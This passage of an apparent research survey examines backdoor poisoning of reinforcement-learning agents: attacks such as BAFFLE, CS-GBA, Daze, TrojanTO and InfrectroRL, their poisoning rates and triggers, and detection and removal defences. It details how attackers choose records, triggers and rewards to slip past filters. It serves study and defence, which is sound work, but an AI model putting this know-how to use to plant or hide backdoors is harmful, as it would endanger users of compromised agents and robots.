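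*BAFFLE*, a 2022 preprint, attacked three simulated robots and a driving agent in this way. The researchers first trained a bad agent on the dataset by having it minimise the return. They then picked 10% of the records at random, added the trigger to each state, replaced the action with the one the bad agent would take there, and raised the reward to the 75th percentile of the dataset's rewards. The trigger set three speed readings to their median values on the robots, and was a small white patch in the corner of the camera image for the driving agent. Because the bad action differs from state to state, the researchers measured the attack by the loss of return when the trigger appears, rather than by ASR.

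Poisoning 10% of the dataset means altering 100,000 records for Half Cheetah and 10,000 for the driving task. The researchers compared rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and chose 10% because it reduced normal performance the least, by an average of 3.4% across four tasks and nine training algorithms. The lowest rate that works may be well below 10%, the smallest rate they compared.

Showing the trigger for 20 consecutive steps once per episode cut the return by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. In every task, this did more damage than showing it for one step in every ten, even though the second pattern produces 100 triggered steps in a full robot episode of 1,000 steps. A robot can presumably recover more easily from one bad move than from 20 in a row.

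The loss in return also depended on the training algorithm. On Hopper, with the trigger in every tenth step, an agent trained to copy the recorded actions lost 83.2% of its return, while one trained with conservative Q-learning lost 40.6%.

### Why cautious algorithms resist rare actions

An offline agent cannot check its estimates by trying things out. If an action is missing from the data, its Q value is a guess, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will often pick one that it has overestimated. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduces this risk by lowering the estimates for actions that are uncommon in the data. For each recorded state and action, it adds a term to the loss:

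α × [log Σ exp Q(state, any action) − Q(state, recorded action)]

The sum runs over all actions, so minimising the first part lowers whichever estimates are high. The second part raises the estimate for the recorded action. Actions that appear often in the data get both adjustments, while rare ones get mostly the first. The constant α sets the strength of the correction.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a state has two actions, the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each, and the ordinary loss is half the squared error. The rarer action makes up a share d of the records for that state. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the two final estimates are equal only if the rarer action's value, before the correction, is higher by

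α × [0.5 ÷ d − 0.5 ÷ (1 − d)]

| Share of the rarer action in the records for the state | Extra value it needs to draw level, with α = 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 4.4 |
| 5% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 49.5 |

An attacker who inserts a rare action into the data must therefore make it look much better than the common action, which is difficult with rewards in the normal range.

However, d is the action's share of the records for that state, not of the whole dataset. If only the attacker's records contain the trigger, every record for a triggered state shows the bad action, so a lookup table would apply hardly any penalty. A neural network also generalizes from similar states without the trigger, where the bad action is rare. The attacker can weaken this effect by choosing a trigger that the network easily distinguishes from ordinary readings, or a bad action close to the recorded ones.

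### Half the budget, spent on chosen records

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, used both methods and altered only 5% of the records. They also replaced *BAFFLE*'s random choice of records. They trained a Q-network on the clean dataset and poisoned the records with the largest *temporal-difference error*:

|reward + γ × highest Q in the next state − Q of the recorded action|

If the network values an action at 50, but the reward is 2 and the discounted value of the next state is 60, the error is 12. Records with large errors cause the largest corrections during training, so changing them should have more influence.

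For the trigger, Zhao and colleagues chose a sensor reading that normally rises and falls with others and set it to its 95th percentile. The reading stays within its usual range, but its combination with the other readings is rare. To find a bad action, they started from the recorded one and changed it to lower its Q value, using small steps to keep it near actions that CQL does not penalize. As in the inception attack, the bad action is credited with the outcome of the good one.

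The following returns are for agents trained with CQL. The trigger appeared in every tenth step.

| Task | Normal return, BAFFLE at 10% | Normal return, CS-GBA at 5% | Return with trigger, BAFFLE | Return with trigger, CS-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,402 | 3,430 | 1,336 | 452 |
| Half Cheetah | 4,695 | 4,726 | 2,944 | 2,873 |
| Hopper | 951 | 1,941 | 29 | 33 |

On Hopper, CS-GBA and BAFFLE do similar damage when the trigger is present, but BAFFLE's agent already performs badly without it. On Walker2D, CS-GBA is clearly stronger, but only when the trigger appears often. When it appeared every twentieth step, the return under CS-GBA was 3,166, or 92% of normal, compared with 3,234 under BAFFLE.

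To find out why the smaller budget was enough, Zhao and colleagues replaced one part of the attack at a time. On Walker2D, with the trigger in every tenth step, the agent's return was 452 with the full attack. It rose to 2,972 when they picked the records at random, to 2,741 when they used BAFFLE's median trigger, and only to 994 when they used an older way of generating bad actions. The choice of records and the trigger therefore both seem essential on Walker2D, and the choice of action matters less. The median trigger probably fails because median readings are common in ordinary states. It also halved the agent's normal return on Hopper.

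Zhao and colleagues do not report how the same trigger affects an unpoisoned agent, and a false sensor reading could disrupt any robot. The version of the attack with randomly chosen records uses the same trigger, so it gives a rough idea of that effect. On Walker2D, the agent lost 15% of its return under this version and 87% under the full attack, so most of the full attack's damage comes from the backdoor. On Half Cheetah, the losses were 31% and 39%, and the false reading alone may explain much of both.

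The 5% poisoning rate is not an established minimum either, because the only other rate tested was 10%. Poisoning the 10% of records with the largest errors cut the triggered return on Walker2D to 213, but it also cut normal performance from 3,430 to 2,382. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop in normal performance to the larger amount of poison. However, BAFFLE altered the same number of records, chosen at random, and left normal performance at 3,402. A likelier cause is that targeting the records with the largest errors overwrote the clean data from which the agent learns most.

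The smaller budget also requires more access, because the attacker needs the complete dataset to rank records by their error. The dataset's publisher has that access, but someone who contributes 5% of the data may not.

### Other datasets and other learners

Poisoning rates have not fallen across the field. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) tested rates of 10% to 40% on driving agents and found that higher rates strengthened the backdoor but worsened normal driving. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) still used budgets of up to 10% in five of its six settings and 15% in the other.

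Much lower poisoning rates can be enough for agents trained by behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), researchers added a small red patch to 5% of the images recorded with the action "gas", or 2.31% of the dataset. The trained agent then chose "gas" almost every time it saw the patch.

This attacker changed only the images, which worked because "gas" was a common action. The two percentages imply that "gas" made up about 46% of the records. If the target action occurred in one record in 1,000, the attacker could mark at most 0.1% of the dataset. Rare target actions therefore still limit attackers who can edit observations but not actions.

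The lowest poisoning rate comes from TrojanTO, in which Dai and colleagues attacked models such as the Decision Transformer. These models predict the next action from earlier states, earlier actions and the return still to be achieved. Changing the rewards of poisoned steps made almost no difference, because the models learn to reproduce actions. Across six tasks and three types of model, TrojanTO had an average attack success rate of 71.9% with 0.3% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 36.9% for BAFFLE with 10% poisoned.

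Those two rates come from different kinds of attack. BAFFLE poisons the data before the victim trains a model. In TrojanTO, the attacker has no access to the original training data and instead trains a finished model further on a small set of trajectories, reusing them as needed. The attack also alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model. When Dai and colleagues tuned the trigger only before adjusting the model, the average ASR fell to 50.7%. The 0.3% is therefore a measure of how little data the attacker needs for this further training, and does not mean that poisoning 0.3% of a victim's dataset would work.

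### A simulator that cannot see the rewards

A simulator often only receives the agent's action and returns the next state, while the victim's program calculates the reward. An attacker who publishes such a simulator cannot read or set the rewards, and cannot falsify the action in the victim's records. Rathbun and colleagues designed the Daze attack for this situation and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

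Daze makes the target action advantageous by controlling what happens after the agent sees the trigger. If the agent chooses the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the agent continue from the same state. Because the simulator never carries out the target action, the agent loses no reward during training even if that action would cause a crash. If the agent chooses any other action, the simulator makes it move randomly for a few steps.

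Suppose a walking robot's expected further return is 90 while it keeps control, and a spell of random moves makes it fall one time in ten, after which it earns nothing. The target action, which avoids the random moves, is then worth about 90, and any other action is worth about 81. The victim's program calculates every reward correctly from what the simulated robot does, so the rewards also stay within their normal range.

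In the practical version of Daze, the random moves last longer the further the agent's action is from the target. The agent therefore does better by getting closer to the target, even if it doesn't hit it, which explains how Daze can work without adding target actions to the training record.

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about an idealised version, assuming that random moves are never part of the best policy, which holds in most tasks worth training an agent for. First, any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state. Second, any such policy is also optimal in the original task. For continuous actions, the first result can hold exactly only if the tolerance is zero, because all actions within the tolerance have the same consequences. Like the earlier guarantees for SleeperNets and the inception attack, the theorems do not give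 the number of triggered steps an agent needs to learn the backdoor.

Rathbun and colleagues compared Daze with versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets that they had adapted to continuous actions. The tests used three simulated robots, and the trigger appeared in 1% of steps. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Task | ASR, Daze | ASR, adapted TrojDRL | ASR, adapted SleeperNets | Normal return, Daze | Normal return, unpoisoned agent |
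|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |

Daze did far better than the other two, even though they could change the rewards. But the comparison leaves out UNIDOOR, which had reached an ASR of 97.0% on Half Cheetah. The scoring is also more generous than in *Angel or Demon*, since an action counts as a hit if every motor is within 0.2 of its target. As in the Bitcoin test of SleeperNets, the trigger was an extra input, which is easy for a network to recognise.

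On four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, the attack success rate was between 97.6% and 99.9%. The poisoning rates leave out steps with random moves, which added up to 0.23% on Atari and about 0.3% on Hopper, so the simulator interfered with somewhat more of the training than the poisoning rates count.

### From simulation to physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues also trained two robots that steer by depth camera, one to cross an intersection and the other to deliver a ball to a table. In simulation, the attack success rates were 92.3% and 93.2%. When they ran the trained policies on real robots with the trigger in view, the first drove into another robot, and the second turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. These demonstrations show that a backdoor can carry over from a simulator to hardware, but they are too few to show how reliably.

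*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* measured success rates on a real TurtleBot3, which navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. The attacker's printed floor patch does not affect the scanner readings, so the same patch appears with many different inputs. The researchers therefore used an image generator to produce many variants of the patch during training and varied their size, brightness and contrast.

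The robot carried out the attacker's manoeuvre in 83.5% of trials with the patch. Without the patch, it reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for an unpoisoned robot. Training with a single fixed patch reduced the attack success rate to 43.4%.

They describe the attacker as someone who can alter only a small share of the training data, 5% in the main tests. However, their training procedure gives the attacker more power than that. After each ordinary update, it adds a second that pushes the robot's output on triggered images directly towards the chosen manoeuvre, which someone who only supplied data could not do. Because of this extra update, the attack doesn't need rewards or for the robot to perform the manoeuvre by chance. This may also explain why it worked on a robot that had already finished training, when most attacks in *Angel or Demon* failed on trained robots.

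The extra update uses 5% of the steps, or 102 of the 2,048 in each round, for a total of about 20,000 triggered steps over the 200 rounds of further training. The attack chooses the steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Choosing steps at random instead lowered the ASR to 51.6%. Raising the share to 10% increased the ASR to 88.7%. Raising it to 15% increased the ASR only to 89.4%, and without the patch the robot reached its goal in only 81.6% of trials.

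### Backdoors that need no poisoned data

At a 2026 AAAI conference, Vyas and colleagues described two attacks that enter through other parts of the supply chain. The first, TrojanentRL, hides in the software component that stores transitions during training. Retraining the agent from scratch does not remove the backdoor, presumably because the same component plants it again. One could still calculate a poisoning rate from the transitions that the component alters, but the data are clean when they reach it.

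The second attack, InfrectroRL, changes the weights of a finished agent and needs no training, validation or test data. In tests on six Atari games, Vyas and colleagues report an almost perfect attack success rate in most cases. Its poisoning rate is zero, so a cap on altered data would not restrict it. The attacker instead has to get the altered model to the user, for example through a site where people download trained agents.

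The following table shows what each attacker controls and what the published rate counts.

| Attack | Attacker's access | What the rate counts | Rate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFFLE | Dataset | Records with a new state, action and reward | 10% | Cautious algorithms give rare actions low values |
| CS-GBA | Complete dataset | The same, in chosen records | 5% | Needs to rank all records; 10% harms normal performance |
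| Red patch on an imitating agent | Images in the dataset | Marked images | 2.31% | Target action must already be common |
| TrojanTO | Finished model and some trajectories | Trajectories used for further training | 0.3% | Target actions away from the limits are hard to learn |
| Daze | Simulator | Steps with the trigger | 0.3% on Atari, 1% on simulated robots | Victim must train in this simulator, and random moves must be costly |
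| Printed patch on TurtleBot3 | Training program | Steps used for the extra update | 5% | Attacker cannot control the laser scanner |
| InfrectroRL | Weights of a finished model | Nothing | None | User must install the altered model |

Rates from different rows are not comparable, so a lower percentage in this table does not mean that an attack is stronger, easier to carry out or harder to notice. TrojanTO and Daze both have an entry of 0.3%, for example, but TrojanTO's counts the whole trajectories that an attacker uses to retrain a finished model, while Daze's counts single steps in a simulator that may run for millions of steps.

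## Whether few alterations keep a backdoor hidden: detection and removal studies

Most of these attacks keep the poisoning rate low so that the victim is less likely to notice. After varying the rate in their two-player games, Wang and colleagues stated the assumption behind this, that a higher rate makes the attack more harmful but less stealthy. Detection studies test this assumption by measuring how many poisoned examples a defender finds at different rates. The best-known detection methods come from image classification, and in some tests they found poisoned examples more easily when there were fewer of them.

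### Two methods from 2018

Both methods examine a trained network's representations of the data rather than the raw images. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of a late layer. The network learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence for "cat", so an image of a car with the trigger and the label "cat" tends to produce different activations from those of real cats. The defender then examines the activations one label at a time.

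In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) find the direction in which a network's activations for examples with the same label vary most. They score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction, then remove the highest-scoring examples and train a new network on the rest. The number they remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they expect.

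In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) compress the activations to a few dimensions and use an algorithm called k-means to split the examples under each label into two groups. K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Clean examples usually split into groups of similar size, so an unusually small group is suspicious. Another test is the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the two groups are separated. On images and film reviews, a score above 0.10 to 0.15 suggested poisoning.

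### Why a few poisoned examples can escape both

Let f be the share of examples under a label that are poisoned, and Δ the distance between the average activations of the clean and the poisoned ones. Along the line joining the two averages, the poisoned examples add this much variance:

f(1 − f)Δ²

Suppose Δ is 5, each group has a variance of 0.5 along this line, and the clean examples have a variance of 1 in the direction in which they vary most.

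| Poisoned share of the label | Added variance | Total variance along the line | Direction the spectral method finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 2.75 | The one towards the poison |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.75 | An unrelated one |
| 0.4% | 0.10 | 0.60 | An unrelated one |

The poisoned examples are equally far from the clean ones in all three rows. The method fails at 1% only because it measures along the wrong direction.

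Clustering fails for the same reason. K-means splits the examples to minimise their average squared distance from the centre of their group. Separating out the poisoned examples reduces this average by f(1 − f)Δ², while splitting a bell-shaped distribution with a variance of 1 down the middle reduces it by about 0.64. In this example, k-means therefore isolates the poisoned examples at a poisoning rate of 10% but splits the clean examples in half at 1%.

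Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if Δ² is at least 6σ²/f, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The distance Δ must therefore be at least about 8σ when the share f is 10%, 24σ when it is 1% and 39σ when it is 0.4%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at shorter distances.

Detection depends on the poisoned share of one label, not of the whole dataset. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small images in ten classes, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of 5,000. They call these rates 5% and 10%, but the added images equal about 0.5% and 1% of the whole dataset. In the eight attacks of their main results, the filter missed at most 7 of the 500 images but up to 57 of the 250, which fits the theory's prediction that a smaller number is harder to find. Those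 57 images were still too few to keep the backdoor working. After retraining, its success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data.

### When less poison was easier to find

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) tested both methods with 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole training set poisoned. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The spectral score is the chance that a poisoned image ranks above a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second column follows from the ten classes being equal in size.

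| Share of dataset poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Attack success rate | Spectral score | Poisoned images found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% |

At a 10% poisoning rate, half of the images in the target class are poisoned. The class average then lies midway between the poisoned and clean groups, so the spectral score does not separate them. Clustering fails because Tamang's program ignores any group that makes up more than 35% of its class. The program needs a limit like this because k-means also splits clean classes. Even with the limit, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the images in two of five runs on clean data.

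On chest X-rays, the spectral score also fell as the rate rose, from 0.986 to 0.894, while clustering found over 99% of the poisoned images at every rate. Both methods are therefore weakest when the poison is a tiny part of a class or about half of it. These tests cover only the larger shares. On CIFAR-10, a cap of 0.4% would allow 200 poisoned images, about 4% of the target class, which is less than either study tested.

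Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models that summarise computer code, in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. The backdoor made the model give the same fixed sentence as its summary of any function containing the trigger. Without a defence, the backdoor worked every time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The success rates below are for models retrained after spectral filtering with the usual settings.

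| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same piece of code | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Randomly varied code | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Code adapted to its surroundings | 0% | 0% | 39% |

The comparison favours the defender at low poisoning rates, because Le and colleagues set the filter to remove 10% or 15% of the data whatever the rate. At a 1% rate, the filter discarded at least nine clean examples for every poisoned one. It also needed more directions, as the attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the filter used one to three, but only 10.8% when it used ten or more. This fits the calculation above, in which a small group of poisoned examples does not determine the direction of greatest variance but may show up in a later one.

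Results with a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, were worse for the defender. At a poisoning rate of 1%, two of the three attacks still had a success rate of 100% after filtering with the usual settings, although more than 99.9% of the remaining data were clean. The filter must have removed over nine-tenths of the poisoned examples, but the rest were enough to plant the backdoor, as one would expect if attacks need a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the data.

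A large number of poisoned examples doesn't guarantee detection either. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, a 2019 study of images that conceal the trigger during training, the spectral filter flagged the 135 most suspicious images in a class of about 800 that contained 100 poisoned ones. In most tests, none of the 135 was poisoned. The clean and poisoned images had similar activations, so Δ was small. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the same weakness in clustering when the trigger is a single pixel.

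The poisoning rate in a detection test can also differ from the rate in the attack. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), for example, keeps all 592 poisoned samples but limits the clean ones to 3,000, which raises the poisoned share from 10% to about 16.5%. By the reasoning above, that makes the poison easier to find than in the full data.

### Filtering the experience of a learning agent

Transitions have no labels, but a defender can group them by the recorded action. *Stop-and-Go* (2020) did this for an agent that controls traffic congestion, grouping 80,000 ordinary samples and 800 with a trigger (about 1% of the total) by whether the agent accelerated or slowed down. Neither of the two detection methods tested could separate the triggered samples. The researchers attribute this to the design of the trigger, which stays within the range of ordinary traffic. The low share of triggered samples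 may also have contributed, but the study tested only one mixture, so it can't show whether the share mattered.

The silhouette scores were 0.74 for the ordinary data and 0.75 for the poisoned data. By the 2018 guideline of 0.10 to 0.15, even the ordinary data would count as poisoned, so a threshold that works for images cannot be used unchanged on an agent's experience.

Falsified actions could also lead a detection test to flag the wrong records, though this is reasoning and not an experimental result. Suppose an agent takes the target action 1,000 times in a million steps, and the attacker writes it into 2,000 other records. The poisoning rate is only 0.2%, but two-thirds of the records with that action are false. A test that flags the smaller group as poisoned would then flag the genuine records. However, the action would appear three times as often as it should, which a simple count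 could reveal.

These filters also need the training data. An owner who trains with PPO would have to save it deliberately, and someone who downloads a finished agent never receives it.

### Searching for the trigger

A defender without the training data can examine the agent instead. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues outline a defence that reconstructs possible triggers and then retrains the agent. To reconstruct a trigger, it searches for the change to the agent's observations that would earn the agent the most under the attacker's rewards. They did not test this step, and a defender does not know those rewards. A defender could instead look for a change that makes the agent take the same action whatever else it observes.

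If a CartPole trigger fixes one of the four readings, a defender could try 1,000 values for each reading, or 4,000 candidates in all. If the trigger fixes two readings, there are six possible pairs and six million candidates. A match would not prove a backdoor, since an unpoisoned agent might also react to an extreme reading by pushing constantly in one direction.

The number of altered transitions does not directly affect such a search. An agent that reliably responds to its trigger should be easier to expose than one that responds half the time, however few transitions the attacker altered.

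### Cleaning what the agent sees

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed removing triggers from observations before the agent receives the observations. The defender records many observations from the clean task and finds the directions in which they vary, then keeps only the components of each new observation in those directions. In Breakout, the top left corner of the screen never changes in normal play, so this removes a small white square used as a trigger there.

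Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, chose a trigger that the cleaning procedure would keep. The trigger was a missing brick in Breakout that looks normal but practically cannot occur under the game's rules. Bricks disappear throughout a game, so clean observations also vary in that part of the screen. Cleaning neutralised the white square, but the agent's score did not recover when the trigger was the missing brick. Both backdoors otherwise followed the method of TrojDRL's strong attacker, so the outcome depended on the kind of alteration, not the number of alterations.

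Estimating the clean directions also took several days, longer than training the agent. The method assumes that the defender has access to the clean task and that the trigger lies outside the normal variation. Many triggers in this field do, including the extra inputs used to test SleeperNets and Daze, but an attacker does not have to use such a trigger.

### Watching the network's activations

Vyas and colleagues then tested whether a trigger that looks ordinary on the screen can still be detected inside the network. They used LavaWorld, a grid in which an agent must get around a wall of lava. The trigger was a cross formed by the wall and extra lava squares. When the cross appeared, the backdoored agent walked into the lava. Without the trigger, it reached its goal about 95% of the time, as did an unpoisoned agent.

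Vyas and colleagues compared the activations of 256 neurons in 1,000 episodes with the trigger and 1,000 in which the agent could see its goal, and found statistically significant differences. They then trained nine simple detectors on 10,000 episodes without a trigger. Each detector learns what normal activations look like and flags those that differ, so the defender does not have to know the trigger. The researchers report that the detectors flagged up to 92% of the episodes with a trigger, with false alarms in 3% of the others.

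This is a good result for a trigger designed to blend in, but it comes from one small task. A defender who has never seen the trigger also couldn't tell in advance which of several detectors would perform best. False alarms matter too, because triggers should be rare in practice. If one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger, the defender gets about 30 false alarms for each episode that contains it. That may be acceptable if an alarm hands control to a human driver, but not if it stops a factory.

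### Retraining the agent

A defender could also train a suspect agent further on clean data, hoping it forgets the backdoor. Ma and colleagues tested this with one million additional steps on Acrobot and five million on Pendulum. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with *super-fine-tuning*, which repeatedly changes the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the network) and had removed backdoors from image classifiers more effectively than ordinary fine-tuning.

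Ordinary fine-tuning gradually lowered the attack success rate with little effect on normal performance, but it did not eliminate the backdoor. With super-fine-tuning, the success rate fell faster, but the agent's normal performance collapsed and did not recover. According to the appendix, the total reduction in attack success was also smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures, so the size of the difference is unclear.

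Ordinary fine-tuning probably works slowly in part because clean training never shows the agent the trigger, so nothing directly corrects the agent's response to it. The collapse may have a cause specific to reinforcement learning. An image classifier can recover from a bad update because its training images stay the same, but an agent that suddenly acts badly also collects worse experience to learn from.

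The experiment does not show how the poisoning rate affects removal. A backdoor planted with fewer examples might fade sooner. But the timing of the poisoning may matter at least as much, since some TrojDRL agents lost their backdoors after an early block of poisoning.

### What a defender could notice

An attack can leave several kinds of evidence, and a low poisoning rate conceals mainly one of them.

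| Trace | Possible check | Effect of a lower poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of altered transitions | Inspect a random sample or look for a separate group | Fewer alterations to find |
| Extreme rewards | Compare every reward with the normal range | Little, since one extreme reward can raise an alarm |
| Actions that do not match the policy's recorded probabilities | Recalculate the probabilities from saved copies of the policy | Little, unless the attacker also changes the recorded probabilities |
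| Unusual states | Compare every observation with normal values and combinations | Little, since one impossible reading can raise an alarm |
| Behaviour after training | Test the agent, search for triggers or monitor its activations | No direct effect, but normal performance may suffer less |

The usual caps offer limited protection against detection, even for the first trace. An inspector who can recognise altered transitions and examines 1,000 at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, 22% at TrojDRL's rate of 0.025% and 3% at BadRL's 0.003%. An attack at the 0.4% cap is therefore likely to stay hidden from an inspector who checks this many transitions only if the altered records look normal.

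A program can check every reward and observation in a run, so the poisoning rate hardly matters when the poisoned values fall outside the normal range. Records that combine normal values in unusual ways, such as a high reward in a state that never earns one, are harder to detect. To find them, the defender has to look for a statistical pattern, which is weaker when there are fewer examples. The proposed alarm for swings in the sharpness of the loss would also rely on indirect evidence of this kind.

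After training, the agent's behaviour is the clearest evidence of a backdoor. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a study of defence during use, describes a sharp drop in return or a persistently repeated action as typical signs of an active backdoor in a single agent. Both signs depend on how the attacker uses the trigger. If the trigger appears for one step in a long episode, there may be no repeated action to notice, and the damage may already have happened.

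### Checking actions against recorded probabilities

Action tampering should leave a trace, though this is inference because the detection studies discussed here did not test for it. PPO normally stores each action with the probability that the policy gave it, because the update compares the old probability with the new one. Suppose the policy gave its chosen action a probability of 90% and the target action 2%. If an attacker replaces only the action, the target action is stored with a probability of 90%. Anyone with a copy of the policy from that moment can recalculate the probability and get 2%. The same check may expose a trigger that the attacker wrote into the stored state after the agent had acted.

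One such mismatch is enough to raise suspicion, so a low poisoning rate does not help against a defender who checks every record.

A careful attacker would also change the stored probability to 2%. Each record then looks plausible by itself, but the target action occurs too often overall. If its probability is 2% at each of a million steps, it should occur about 20,000 times, with a standard deviation of 140. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, with the action replaced in half of the poisoned records, the excess would be about 1,960, or 14 standard deviations. At 0.025%, the excess would be about 120 and could easily arise by chance.

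A low poisoning rate therefore protects this attacker, but less so if the target action is rare. An action with a probability of 0.01% should occur about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 10, so an excess of 120 would be obvious.

The check requires logs and copies of the policy that the attacker cannot alter. A company that trains its own agents could store them on a separate system. A customer who outsources the training would have to trust logs from the suspected attacker. DQN normally stores no probabilities, so the defender would need a separate record of the executed actions.

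### Three aims that conflict

*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a trade-off in attacks that edit finished episodes. The attacker wants a trigger that is hard to see, few altered steps, and rewards that remain consistent with the agent's value estimates. A fainter trigger is usually harder to learn, so it may take more examples or stronger rewards. Stronger rewards distort the value estimates and may be detectable in the data. Making fewer alterations can therefore make the remaining ones easier to notice.

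The paper's attack, SpecDRL, tries to meet all three aims. It places the trigger in the parts of the observation to which the agent is least sensitive. It then poisons the most influential steps, selected by their future return and temporal-difference error, and calculates rewards that keep the value estimates nearly consistent. The paper reports an attack success rate of almost 100% on 12 Atari games, with normal performance preserved.

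SpecDRL also limits how far the total return may change, but this alone does not keep each reward within its normal range. In the CartPole example for SleeperNets, the computed rewards of 89.7 and −88.1 on two successive steps add up to 1.6, close to the normal total of 2. An inspector who compared only episode totals would probably miss them, but a program that checked each reward would flag both.
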